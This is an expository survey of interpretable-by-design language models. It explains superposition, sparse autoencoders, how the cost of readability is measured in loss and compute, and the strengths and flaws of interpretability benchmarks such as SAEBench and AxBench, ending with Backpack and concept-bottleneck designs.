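# Interpretable-by-design language models at scale: what transparency costs and how it is measured

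## What it means to build a readable language model, and to scale one

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the predictions are good. Engineers choose the model's layout and the training procedure, but not what the individual parameters come to mean, and for the most part nobody can tell by looking at them.

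Most interpretability research is post-hoc, meaning that researchers analyse a finished model that was not trained to be readable. A smaller line of work builds models that are interpretable by design. Developers train readable parts into the model, which uses them to make its predictions. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much developers give up to get the readable parts and whether those parts stay readable as the model grows.

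### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Given the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into a", a transformer first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Here each of the six words can be one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers. These vectors are the starting values of the hidden states, one for each position in the sentence.

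The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, say 24 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the final "a" it computes a weight for each token so far and adds in a correspondingly weighted mix of what those positions hold, so that the hidden state at "a" can come to reflect that somebody poured something and that it was tea. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

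h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the final hidden state is the original token vector plus everything the layers added.

To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. The result is that token's logit. Suppose the vocabulary has only three entries, with logits of 9 for "cup", 8 for "mug" and 1 for "river". Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.02%. If the next token in the text is "cup", the model's error on it is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31 nats. The validation loss is this error averaged over text held out from training, and lower is better.

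Anyone who has the parameters can compute every number in this process, but the 731st number in the hidden state has no evident meaning.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to only one thing, such as tea, pouring or French, and researchers call them monosemantic. In language models, polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are far more common.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in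 each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

A model can store more features than it has neurons because features are rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features share a single number, which goes up by 1 when "tea" is present and down by 1 when "tax law" is. A positive value then means tea and a negative value means tax law. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is. If each occurs independently in 1% of passages, that happens in one passage in 10,000. The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the dimension, so the number of features that can be stored this way also grows quickly. But because the directions are not exactly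 perpendicular, they interfere, and activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. And since there are more directions than neurons, each direction cannot align with a separate neuron.

Real language models need to pack features this way because they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract ideas, in at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in four families of open models. In their toy models, networks of the same width had lower loss when superposition was stronger. This is a reason to expect higher loss from a readable design that prevents features from sharing dimensions.

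Researchers have not settled whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions stay perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

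### Analysing afterwards and designing in advance

The simplest post-hoc tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is about drinks. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the report on a readable model called Steerling-8B, notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property entirely. It also cites experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property inside the hidden state and see whether the prediction changes.

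Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more ambitious, because nobody has to name the property beforehand. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary D. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how strongly each feature is active. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the other penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. SAEs have recovered millions of features, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons, and interventions on some of them do change a model's behaviour. But SAEs that start from different random seeds yield different sets of features. Shi and colleagues also cite a result that should worry anyone who relies on the usual tests: SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of them.

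Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of it: a direction that an SAE returns, a component on which the model's later computation depends, and a property of the text itself, such as being a noun. Post-hoc researchers find SAE directions and hope that they match the other two. A designer can instead start with the components, by building the model so that some of its computation has to pass through them.

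If raising or lowering a readable variable changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, the model uses that variable, but the variable's label may still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that has also come to encode gender. This problem is called leakage, and a design that makes each variable's effect on the output exactly calculable can suffer from it as badly as any other.

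### Readable where?

Developers have made three different things readable, and they are easy to run together because "interpretable" covers all of them.

One place to make a model readable is the last step before the output. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which leaves the transformer's layers as they are and rewrites the final hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, the prototypes, plus a remainder. Because each logit is a dot product with the hidden state, it splits into the same parts. A logit of 9 for "cup" might consist of 5 from a prototype for kitchenware, 2 from one for pouring, and 2 from the remainder. The remainder is a residual channel, meaning a part of the hidden state that the readable layer doesn't explain but the model may still use. This breakdown is exact, but it doesn't show how the 24 layers before it produced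 a hidden state that resembles the kitchenware prototype. Steerling-8B also works at this last step, with named concepts in place of prototypes.

A designer can instead try to make the features in every layer readable. The ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues reduces the input of each MLP to a sparse set of features. One could then list the features active at each stage on the way from "tea" to "cup". However, the weights between stages remain dense, so the list alone does not explain why one set of features led to another.

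The remaining option is to simplify the connections. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others and a person can trace a circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries out one task. The circuit shows how the units are connected, but someone still has to work out what they respond to.

So a model can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in the other two. Madsen and colleagues explicitly limit their definition of inherent interpretability to particular questions about an output and do not extend it to every neuron or attention head.

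### Must readability cost accuracy?

The belief that interpretability must reduce accuracy is older than language models. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", as quoted in Rudin's (2025) *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The US defence research agency DARPA built a funding programme around the same idea. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Their chart shows deep learning with high performance and low explainability, and decision trees with the reverse.

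The best-known reply is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (preprint 2018, journal version 2019), which calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin pointed out that DARPA's chart plots no data and has no units on its axes. Rudin's own evidence came from tables of meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the models and correct the data brought larger gains. In criminal justice, a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 inputs. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review of this debate, cites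 a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by under 5% in accuracy on average.

Rudin later explained the missing trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by arguing that noisy data admit many different models of about equal accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple. Rudin treats language and vision as non-noisy problems, where the input determines the answer, and grants that very complex networks perform best on them. Next-token prediction doesn't fit this classification well, since "She poured the tea into a" has no single correct continuation. But even if language counts as noisy, the argument also requires a simple class of models that can approximate the complex ones well, and no one has such a class for English. A closer precedent is the earlier paper's more cautious remark that even in computer vision, designers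 can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. In that case the network stays large, but part of it becomes readable. Whether the same holds for language models, and with what trade-offs, has to be measured.

### Two ways to state the price

Rudin also warned that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by comparing an old simple method with a new complex one. A fair test compares a readable model with an ordinary one that the same team trained on similar data. The two models can be matched in either of two ways.

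If both models get the same training compute, the cost is the loss gap, the readable model's validation loss minus the ordinary model's. If both must reach the same loss, the cost is the compute multiplier:

k = C(readable) / C(ordinary), at equal validation loss

To find how much compute an ordinary model needs to match a readable model's loss, researchers train ordinary models of increasing size, plot loss against compute, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches that loss. They usually estimate compute as 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

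The gap in loss at equal compute can look small even when the compute multiplier at equal loss is large, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Suppose an ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.90 with 1 unit of compute and 2.80 with 10 units, while a readable model needs 10 units to reach 2.90. With 10 units each, the readable model's loss is 0.10 higher, a difference of less than 4%, but it needs 10 times as much compute as the ordinary model to reach 2.90.

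Experiments on ordinary transformers can detect small improvements. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tested a small change to the way a transformer encodes word order. At 217 million parameters, the change lowered the loss by 0.0066 nats, three to seven times the variation between repeated runs. At 2.5 billion parameters, the unmodified design needed 3.4% more compute to match the modified one.

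Readable designs have needed far more compute than that. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.81 after 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary model of the same class reached a similar loss, 2.83, after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues put the compute multiplier at 8 to 14, and cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models. Even these figures can mislead, because they count only arithmetic and leave out the time a chip spends fetching numbers from memory, which in some sparse designs is longer than the time spent on arithmetic.

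### Two questions about scale

Scaling a model up means giving it more parameters and more training text, and therefore more compute. This raises the questions of what is lost by making the model readable and whether it stays readable as it grows.

Whether the penalty for readability grows with scale depends partly on whether it is measured as a gap in loss or as a multiple of compute. Loss roughly follows L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. If a readable model always needs k times the compute, its loss is E + A·(C/k)^(−α), and the gap to the ordinary model is A·(k^α − 1)·C^(−α). That gap shrinks as C rises, even though k stays the same. The reverse case is more worrying, because the loss gap can hold steady while the compute multiplier grows. If the invented example is extended to 100 units of compute, the ordinary model reaches a loss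 of 2.75 and the readable one 2.85, so the gap is still 0.10. But the ordinary model passed 2.85 at roughly 3 units, so the multiplier has risen from 10 to about 30.

A model can become less readable in several ways while its loss stays good. The features may become too numerous for anyone to check; post-hoc work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, reported as many as 34 million. Labels may leak more as the model relies more on the variables behind them, or the residual channel may come to dominate. Ley and colleagues say that when the remainder dominates in their design, the model is relying on information that the prototypes do not capture. A model that sends most of its prediction through the residual channel is close to an ordinary transformer, so it will show a small loss gap. A small gap therefore can't be judged a good result without a figure for how much of the prediction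 the readable part carries.

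## How interpretability is scored

Researchers can compare two language models by validation loss if both use the same tokens and test text. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so researchers use several tests, each of which covers only part of what they want from a readable feature.

Most of the tests come from work on SAEs, and designers of readable models have borrowed them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The SAEs took their input from the middle layers of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

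The simplest of the eight measures the damage from replacing the real hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. If H is the model's ordinary loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss with the hidden state set to zero, then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

With invented losses of 2.5, 2.6 and 12.5, the result is a near-perfect 0.99, even though the reconstruction has raised the loss by 0.1 nats. In the earlier invented example, a gap of that size corresponded to a tenfold difference in compute. A readable-by-design model has no reconstruction to swap in, so the equivalent damage appears in its own validation loss.

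### Matching features to concepts

Sparse probing starts with labelled texts, say 1,000 short biographies, half of them of nurses. The researcher runs them through the model, records how strongly each feature fires, and picks the k features whose average activity differs most between the two groups. A linear classifier then sorts new biographies using only those k features. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single feature separates nurses from everyone else. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and single entries of Gemma-2-2B's hidden state reached 0.65 in SAEBench. All the SAEs did better, but their scores fell within a narrow range.

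Like any probe, this one does not show whether the model uses the information. It also picks the best of tens of thousands of candidate features, and in a dictionary that large, some feature may match "nurse" by chance. It covers only concepts with labelled data, so most of the dictionary goes untested.

Automatic description scoring needs no labelled concepts. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature, such as "hot drinks". A second model, or another copy of the first, uses the description to predict which passages in a fresh set activate the feature. In one typical version, the set has 50 passages that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions.

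Random passages make it easier for an overly broad description to score well. Suppose the feature fires only on green tea. A judge given the description "hot drinks" will accept all 50 activating passages and reject nearly all the random ones, because few random passages mention any drink. The score is close to 1, although the description is much too broad. Passages about coffee would expose the mistake, but the test set rarely includes them.

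A worse problem is that these scores can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random parameters found features that scored about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the finding to "many settings", across a wide range of Pythia sizes. A plausible explanation is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words. Such features are easy to describe but reveal nothing the network has learned.

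Description scoring can also miss a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so the word "pig" should activate both a pig feature and a mammal feature. But training penalizes an SAE for each active feature, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by building the mammal direction into the pig feature and switching the mammal feature off. The apparent mammal feature then represents only mammals other than pigs. A judge given the description "mammals" would still predict its activations correctly most of the time.

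The absorption test in SAEBench uses spelling, because the right answer is always known. Researchers train a probe for, say, "starts with S", find the main features for that letter, and look for S-words on which those features don't fire and others supply the missing information. A feature might fire on 95% of S-words but not on an arbitrary 5%. Lower scores are better. The Matryoshka SAE was designed to address this fault. Its training makes the early part of the dictionary reconstruct the hidden state alone, so general features can't rely on specialised ones. Shi and colleagues report that this cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. But the test covers only first letters, and on board-game models, where researchers know the true features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other kinds.

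### Changing a feature

The RAVEL test in SAEBench measures whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. The model normally completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy some of Tokyo's feature values over to Paris, turn the result back into a hidden state and let the model continue. If the edit succeeds, the model completes the first sentence with "Japan" and still completes the second with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

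This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the model's own output has to change. However, a training procedure chooses which feature values to copy, so a good score shows that some subset of features can produce the change, not that anyone could have identified that subset beforehand.

Two tests in SAEBench that need less compute set features to zero and measure the effect on a classifier instead of on the model's output. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on skewed data, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. They then zero the features most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising doctors. For targeted probe perturbation, they zero the features tied to one profession and check that only the classifier for that profession becomes less accurate. Neither test shows what the language model would have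 written, because the model never runs on the edited state.

They also have more basic faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, which Chanin helped build. On synthetic data with known features, the correlation-removal test at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When 500 features were zeroed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

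### Steering, and the comparison with prompting

In a steering test, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model answers an ordinary request. The answer should then involve the feature's concept, which is a more demanding requirement than a changed fact. A multiple that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent.

AxBench is the main benchmark for this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took the published descriptions of SAE features for two instruction-following Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers. For every concept, each steering method ran on ten instructions at 14 strengths. Half the instructions served to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the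 concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero.

When scores are uneven, their harmonic mean is lower than their ordinary average. In an invented example with only two of the scores, one method gets 1.8 for concept and 0.4 for fluency, because it forces tea into every sentence and makes the text incoherent. Another method gets 1.1 for each. Both have an ordinary average of 1.1. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2ab/(a + b), which gives 1.44/2.2, or about 0.65, for the first method and 1.1 for the second.

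Wu and colleagues also tested detection, which means telling whether a passage contains a concept. Here the test set included hard passages that used a related word in a different sense. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
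|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling the Gemma model to include the concept. Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering, and above 1.07 at both layers of the larger model. Even the difference in means, which takes the average hidden state over passages with the concept and subtracts the average over passages without it, steered better than SAE features.

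The SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six was rated at least 1 on all three counts. The ratings are whole numbers, so an answer that meets this minimum has an overall score of at least 1, and any other answer scores 0.

The table also shows that detection scores are a poor predictor of steering scores. The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but was the worst at steering of those listed. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. A readable model that predicts its own concepts accurately may likewise be hard to control through them.

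Some of the SAEs' poor performance comes from the published descriptions, as Wu and colleagues themselves point out. An automatic pipeline wrote them, and they tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, a self-described partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured how much of each post activated it, compared that with the tags, and kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs. They also filtered out features with little apparent effect on the output, though skipping this step made only a modest difference. On several of the sites' topics, steering with the remaining features did about as well as the original LoRA result, but prompting still did better.

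This is good evidence that wrong labels had lowered the scores of SAE features, since the gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept rating, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because AxBench sampled from a whole list of features while the rebuttal selected the best-labelled ones, and prompting also improved on the new, simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases in which the judge model gave 0 for a concept that was plainly there. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people score somewhat more generously than the judge on some of the ratings, but found no clear bias towards either method.

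Whether steering should be compared with prompting depends on the purpose. Prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to write about baseball, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that feature steering amounts to "controlled damage" to the model. But prompting doesn't show what any internal variable means. If raising a variable labelled "baseball" produces text about baseball, that supports the label, even if a prompt would have produced better text. This result doesn't rule out leakage or show that the model relies on the variable when it isn't being steered.

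The exchange added to an older dispute about whether the field should have benchmarks. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, two interpretability researchers, have argued that the field's goals are still unsettled and that researchers need room to explore without fixed metrics. An AxBench co-author answered in *Methodological disaster zone*, the annotated lyrics to a 2026 song about the dispute. The co-author argues that without benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while a newcomer with a better idea has no way to prove it. The co-author also concedes that benchmarks can push people to refine old ideas when they should be trying new ones.

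### Counting parts and asking people

Another approach is to count the parts an explanation needs. Researchers choose a narrow task, such as picking "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and estimate how much each unit contributes to it. They keep the units with the largest effects, which form a circuit, and hold all the others at their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the original task performance that remains. If circuits from two models, or from two ways of dividing up one model, are equally faithful, the smaller one should be easier to study.

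Shi and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on Pythia-70M, which compared SAE features with neurons on subject-verb agreement. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The comparison overstates the features' advantage in two ways. The circuits that the researchers went on to interpret were even smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The count also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which the circuits include but do not explain. Removing that error from the main path through the model severely disrupts the model, so the readable circuit still depends on an uninterpreted component, much like a residual channel.

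Models with readable connections have no such error term, so circuit size is a more natural measure for them. OpenAI uses it to assess weight-sparse transformers. However, a small circuit may still be hard to understand. Ten units whose function nobody can identify are harder to explain than thirty that each do something obvious. A circuit for one grammatical task may also behave differently on other text.

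Human ratings come closest to measuring readability. Raters see passages on which a feature fires and judge whether the passages have something in common, ideally without knowing which method produced the feature. Shi and colleagues report that in one such study, raters found the Gated SAE's features about as interpretable as those of the earlier standard design, even though the Gated SAE reconstructs hidden states better.

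Ratings can also mislead. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset that supplied the passages. A rater who sees only one dataset would have no reason to suspect this. Rating is also slow enough that, at one minute each, the 34 million features reported for Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person about 280 working years. This is the practical reason to use description scoring despite its faults, since a language model can do the reading instead.

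### When the metrics disagree

SAEBench found that an SAE that does well on some tests doesn't necessarily do well on the rest, so the tests don't all measure one underlying quality. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, but they reconstructed hidden states less well than several rivals. Most earlier work judged SAEs by reconstruction, which would have ranked Matryoshka SAEs below those rivals.

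The disagreement matters most for questions of scale, because the choice of metric can determine whether interpretability appears to rise or fall with dictionary size. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, description scores and reconstruction generally improved, while absorption got worse for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most kinds also got worse at correlation removal, but Chanin's audit makes that result hard to rely on.

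Scores are also hard to compare across language models of different sizes. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on correlation removal in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts too weakly for such tests to work. If so, a larger model may score higher because it represents professions better, even if its features are no easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

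Small differences can be unreliable even within a single metric. Chanin trained four slight variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and checked whether 34 versions of the metrics could distinguish them. Only seven could do so reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were the RAVEL score and two settings of an enlarged probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. On several of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best in each training run.

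### Random baselines

The sharpest challenge to the tests came from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first used artificial data made from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%.

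They then tested deliberately restricted SAEs on real models. The "frozen decoder" version kept every feature's direction at its random starting value. The "frozen encoder" version kept the weights that determine when a feature fires at their random starting values. The "soft-frozen" version let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or higher. If the standard tests detect learned structure, all three versions should have done much worse than normal SAEs.

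The soft-frozen version came close to a normal SAE or beat it on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance against the normal SAE's 85%, scored 0.88 against 0.90 on descriptions, and at one sparsity setting reached 0.78 on RAVEL, above the normal SAE's range of 0.72 to 0.74. But "soft-frozen" allows more learning than the name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree turn towards something useful reflects a good deal of learning.

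The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their results are more mixed. They explained only about 60% of the variance. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, clearly below a normal SAE. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. On sparse probing with a single feature, however, the frozen decoder matched a normal SAE at 0.70 in one setting, and the frozen encoder was only 0.05 behind. The evidence is therefore strongest against sparse probing as a metric and weakest against causal edits. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the metrics and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs.

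Chanin's audit, published three months later, is the closest thing to a reply, and it partly supports sparse probing. Among SAEs trained on artificial data, those that had recovered the true features better also tended to get higher probing scores. This is compatible with the random baselines, because a test can rank SAEs in roughly the right order even if it gives a poor one a fairly high score. The audit also found that, with 16 features allowed, probes for single features scored above 0.99 on almost every SAE, including some with mediocre recovery. Description scoring and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check either against known features, and the results from random networks remain unanswered for description scoring in particular.

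Some researchers now include a random baseline in the measurement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the similarity between separately trained dictionaries alongside the similarity expected of random ones. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the trained dictionaries were barely more similar to each other than random ones would be.

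A readable model needs an equivalent control, but the frozen decoder doesn't always work as one. In the ParityTransformer, Mack and colleagues deliberately use random-looking feature directions, fixed by formula from the start. They hypothesize that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if the rest of the model has to work through it. A fairer control would be an untrained copy of the whole model, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues.

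### Why scores from different designs do not line up

The units being scored are features in an SAE, named concepts in a concept bottleneck, prototypes in PRISM, and neurons in an ordinary transformer. A sparse probe that picks the best of 65,000 SAE features has many more chances of a lucky match than one that picks the best of a few thousand neurons. In description scoring, an SAE feature gets a description written to fit its behaviour, but a named concept has its label before training, so the right test is whether that label predicts when the concept fires.

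Designers even have some choice in what counts as one unit. Features in the ParityTransformer can take positive or negative values, and Mack and colleagues found that a feature's two signs usually have unrelated meanings, so they count each sign as a separate feature in their tests. This is reasonable, since the sign is visible to anyone inspecting the feature. It also doubles the number of candidates and turns a feature with two unrelated meanings into two features with one meaning each.

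The other obstacle is that some metrics are also training objectives. SAE training minimises reconstruction error, so good reconstruction mostly shows that the training worked. With readable models, training can target other scores too. Mack and colleagues tried two optional terms in the training loss. Rewarding features whose strength varies widely raised sparse-probing scores in pilot runs, and penalising poor reconstruction raised description scores. Their large model had a validation loss of 2.842 with these terms and 2.808 without them. Steerling-8B's developers likewise optimise interpretability together with language modelling, and one of their four metrics is how accurately the model predicts concepts, which its training labels teach it to do.

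A metric can still be useful when a model has been trained on it. Validation loss, for example, measures the training objective on held-out text, and it is widely accepted because predicting text is what a language model is trained to do. A concept-prediction score, however, is a proxy for whether a person can rely on the label. If the same automatic annotator labels both the training text and the test text, a model can score highly by copying the annotator's mistakes, and testing on new documents won't reveal this. For such a model, tests it wasn't trained on, such as causal edits or blinded human ratings, are better evidence.

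The most informative comparisons so far keep as much as possible fixed. Mack and colleagues compare the ParityTransformer with an ordinary transformer that has a post-hoc SAE and about the same validation loss, and run the same tests on both. A difference in scores then can't come from one model being better at language, though it can still come from the units or from the extra terms in the training loss.

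## Early designs: Backpack models and concept bottlenecks

Later interpretable models borrow from two designs that predate most of these tests. The Backpack makes each prediction by adding up fixed vectors that anyone can look up. The concept bottleneck first computes variables that people named in advance, then makes its prediction from them.

### Several fixed vectors for every word

In the final hidden state of an ordinary transformer, nobody can separate what "tea" contributed from everything else. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each token in the vocabulary 16 vectors that stay the same in every sentence. They call these sense vectors. The output at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

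oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight. This sum replaces the final hidden state, so each logit is exactly the sum of one contribution per sense per token. In "She poured the tea into a", one can see how much each of the 16 senses of "tea" added to the logit for "cup".

Only the weights depend on context, and an otherwise ordinary transformer computes them. A Backpack therefore still contains an opaque model. It shows which senses contributed to a prediction and how much weight each received, but not why.

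Because a sense vector is fixed, a person can interpret it by listing the vocabulary entries whose logits it raises most. For one sense of "science", the list includes "fiction", "literacy" and "denial". Another sense raises "replication" and "citation", and a third raises forms of "settled". These are not dictionary senses, and nobody labelled them before training. The same sense number often plays a similar role across words. Sense 14 of a verb, for example, tends to raise the logits of its likely objects, such as "bridges" and "wall" for "build". The lists give only a partial view, since every sense affects the logit of every vocabulary entry. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens also means there are some 800,000 sense vectors to inspect. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

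The case for editing Backpack models is stronger, because a change to a sense vector applies wherever the word appears. *Backpack Language Models* reports that sense 10 of many profession nouns, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favours stereotyped pronouns. Bias was measured on prompts like "My CEO said that" as the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", divided by that of the other, so 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 cut the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and reducing it by an amount tuned for each profession brought the ratio to 2.16. A similar edit to the token vectors of an ordinary transformer only lowered the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. The prompts were simple, with one profession in each.

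*Backpack Language Models* also describes steering the model towards a topic by raising the weights of related senses. This worked at least as well as PPLM, a much slower method for ordinary transformers, although the unmodified transformer's text scored better on quality than the Backpack's. A final experiment replaced the "Apple" component of the sense vectors for "MacBook" with "HP". The model then continued sentences about the MacBook with talk of HP's computing strategy. The paper supports this result with a few samples and no score.

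### What a Backpack costs

The largest of these models has 170 million parameters, with 124 million in the transformer that computes the weights and nearly all the rest in the sense vectors. After training on 52 billion tokens of web text, it reached a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so their losses differ by about 0.005 nats.

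The Backpack has 46 million more parameters in this comparison, and the advantage they gave it shrank as the models grew. A Backpack containing a 30-million-parameter transformer had a perplexity of 31.5, compared with 34.4 for the transformer alone. With a 70-million-parameter transformer, the figures were 23.5 and 24.5. The largest Backpack scored lower than its transformer alone on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%), but it was better at predicting final words that depend on distant context.

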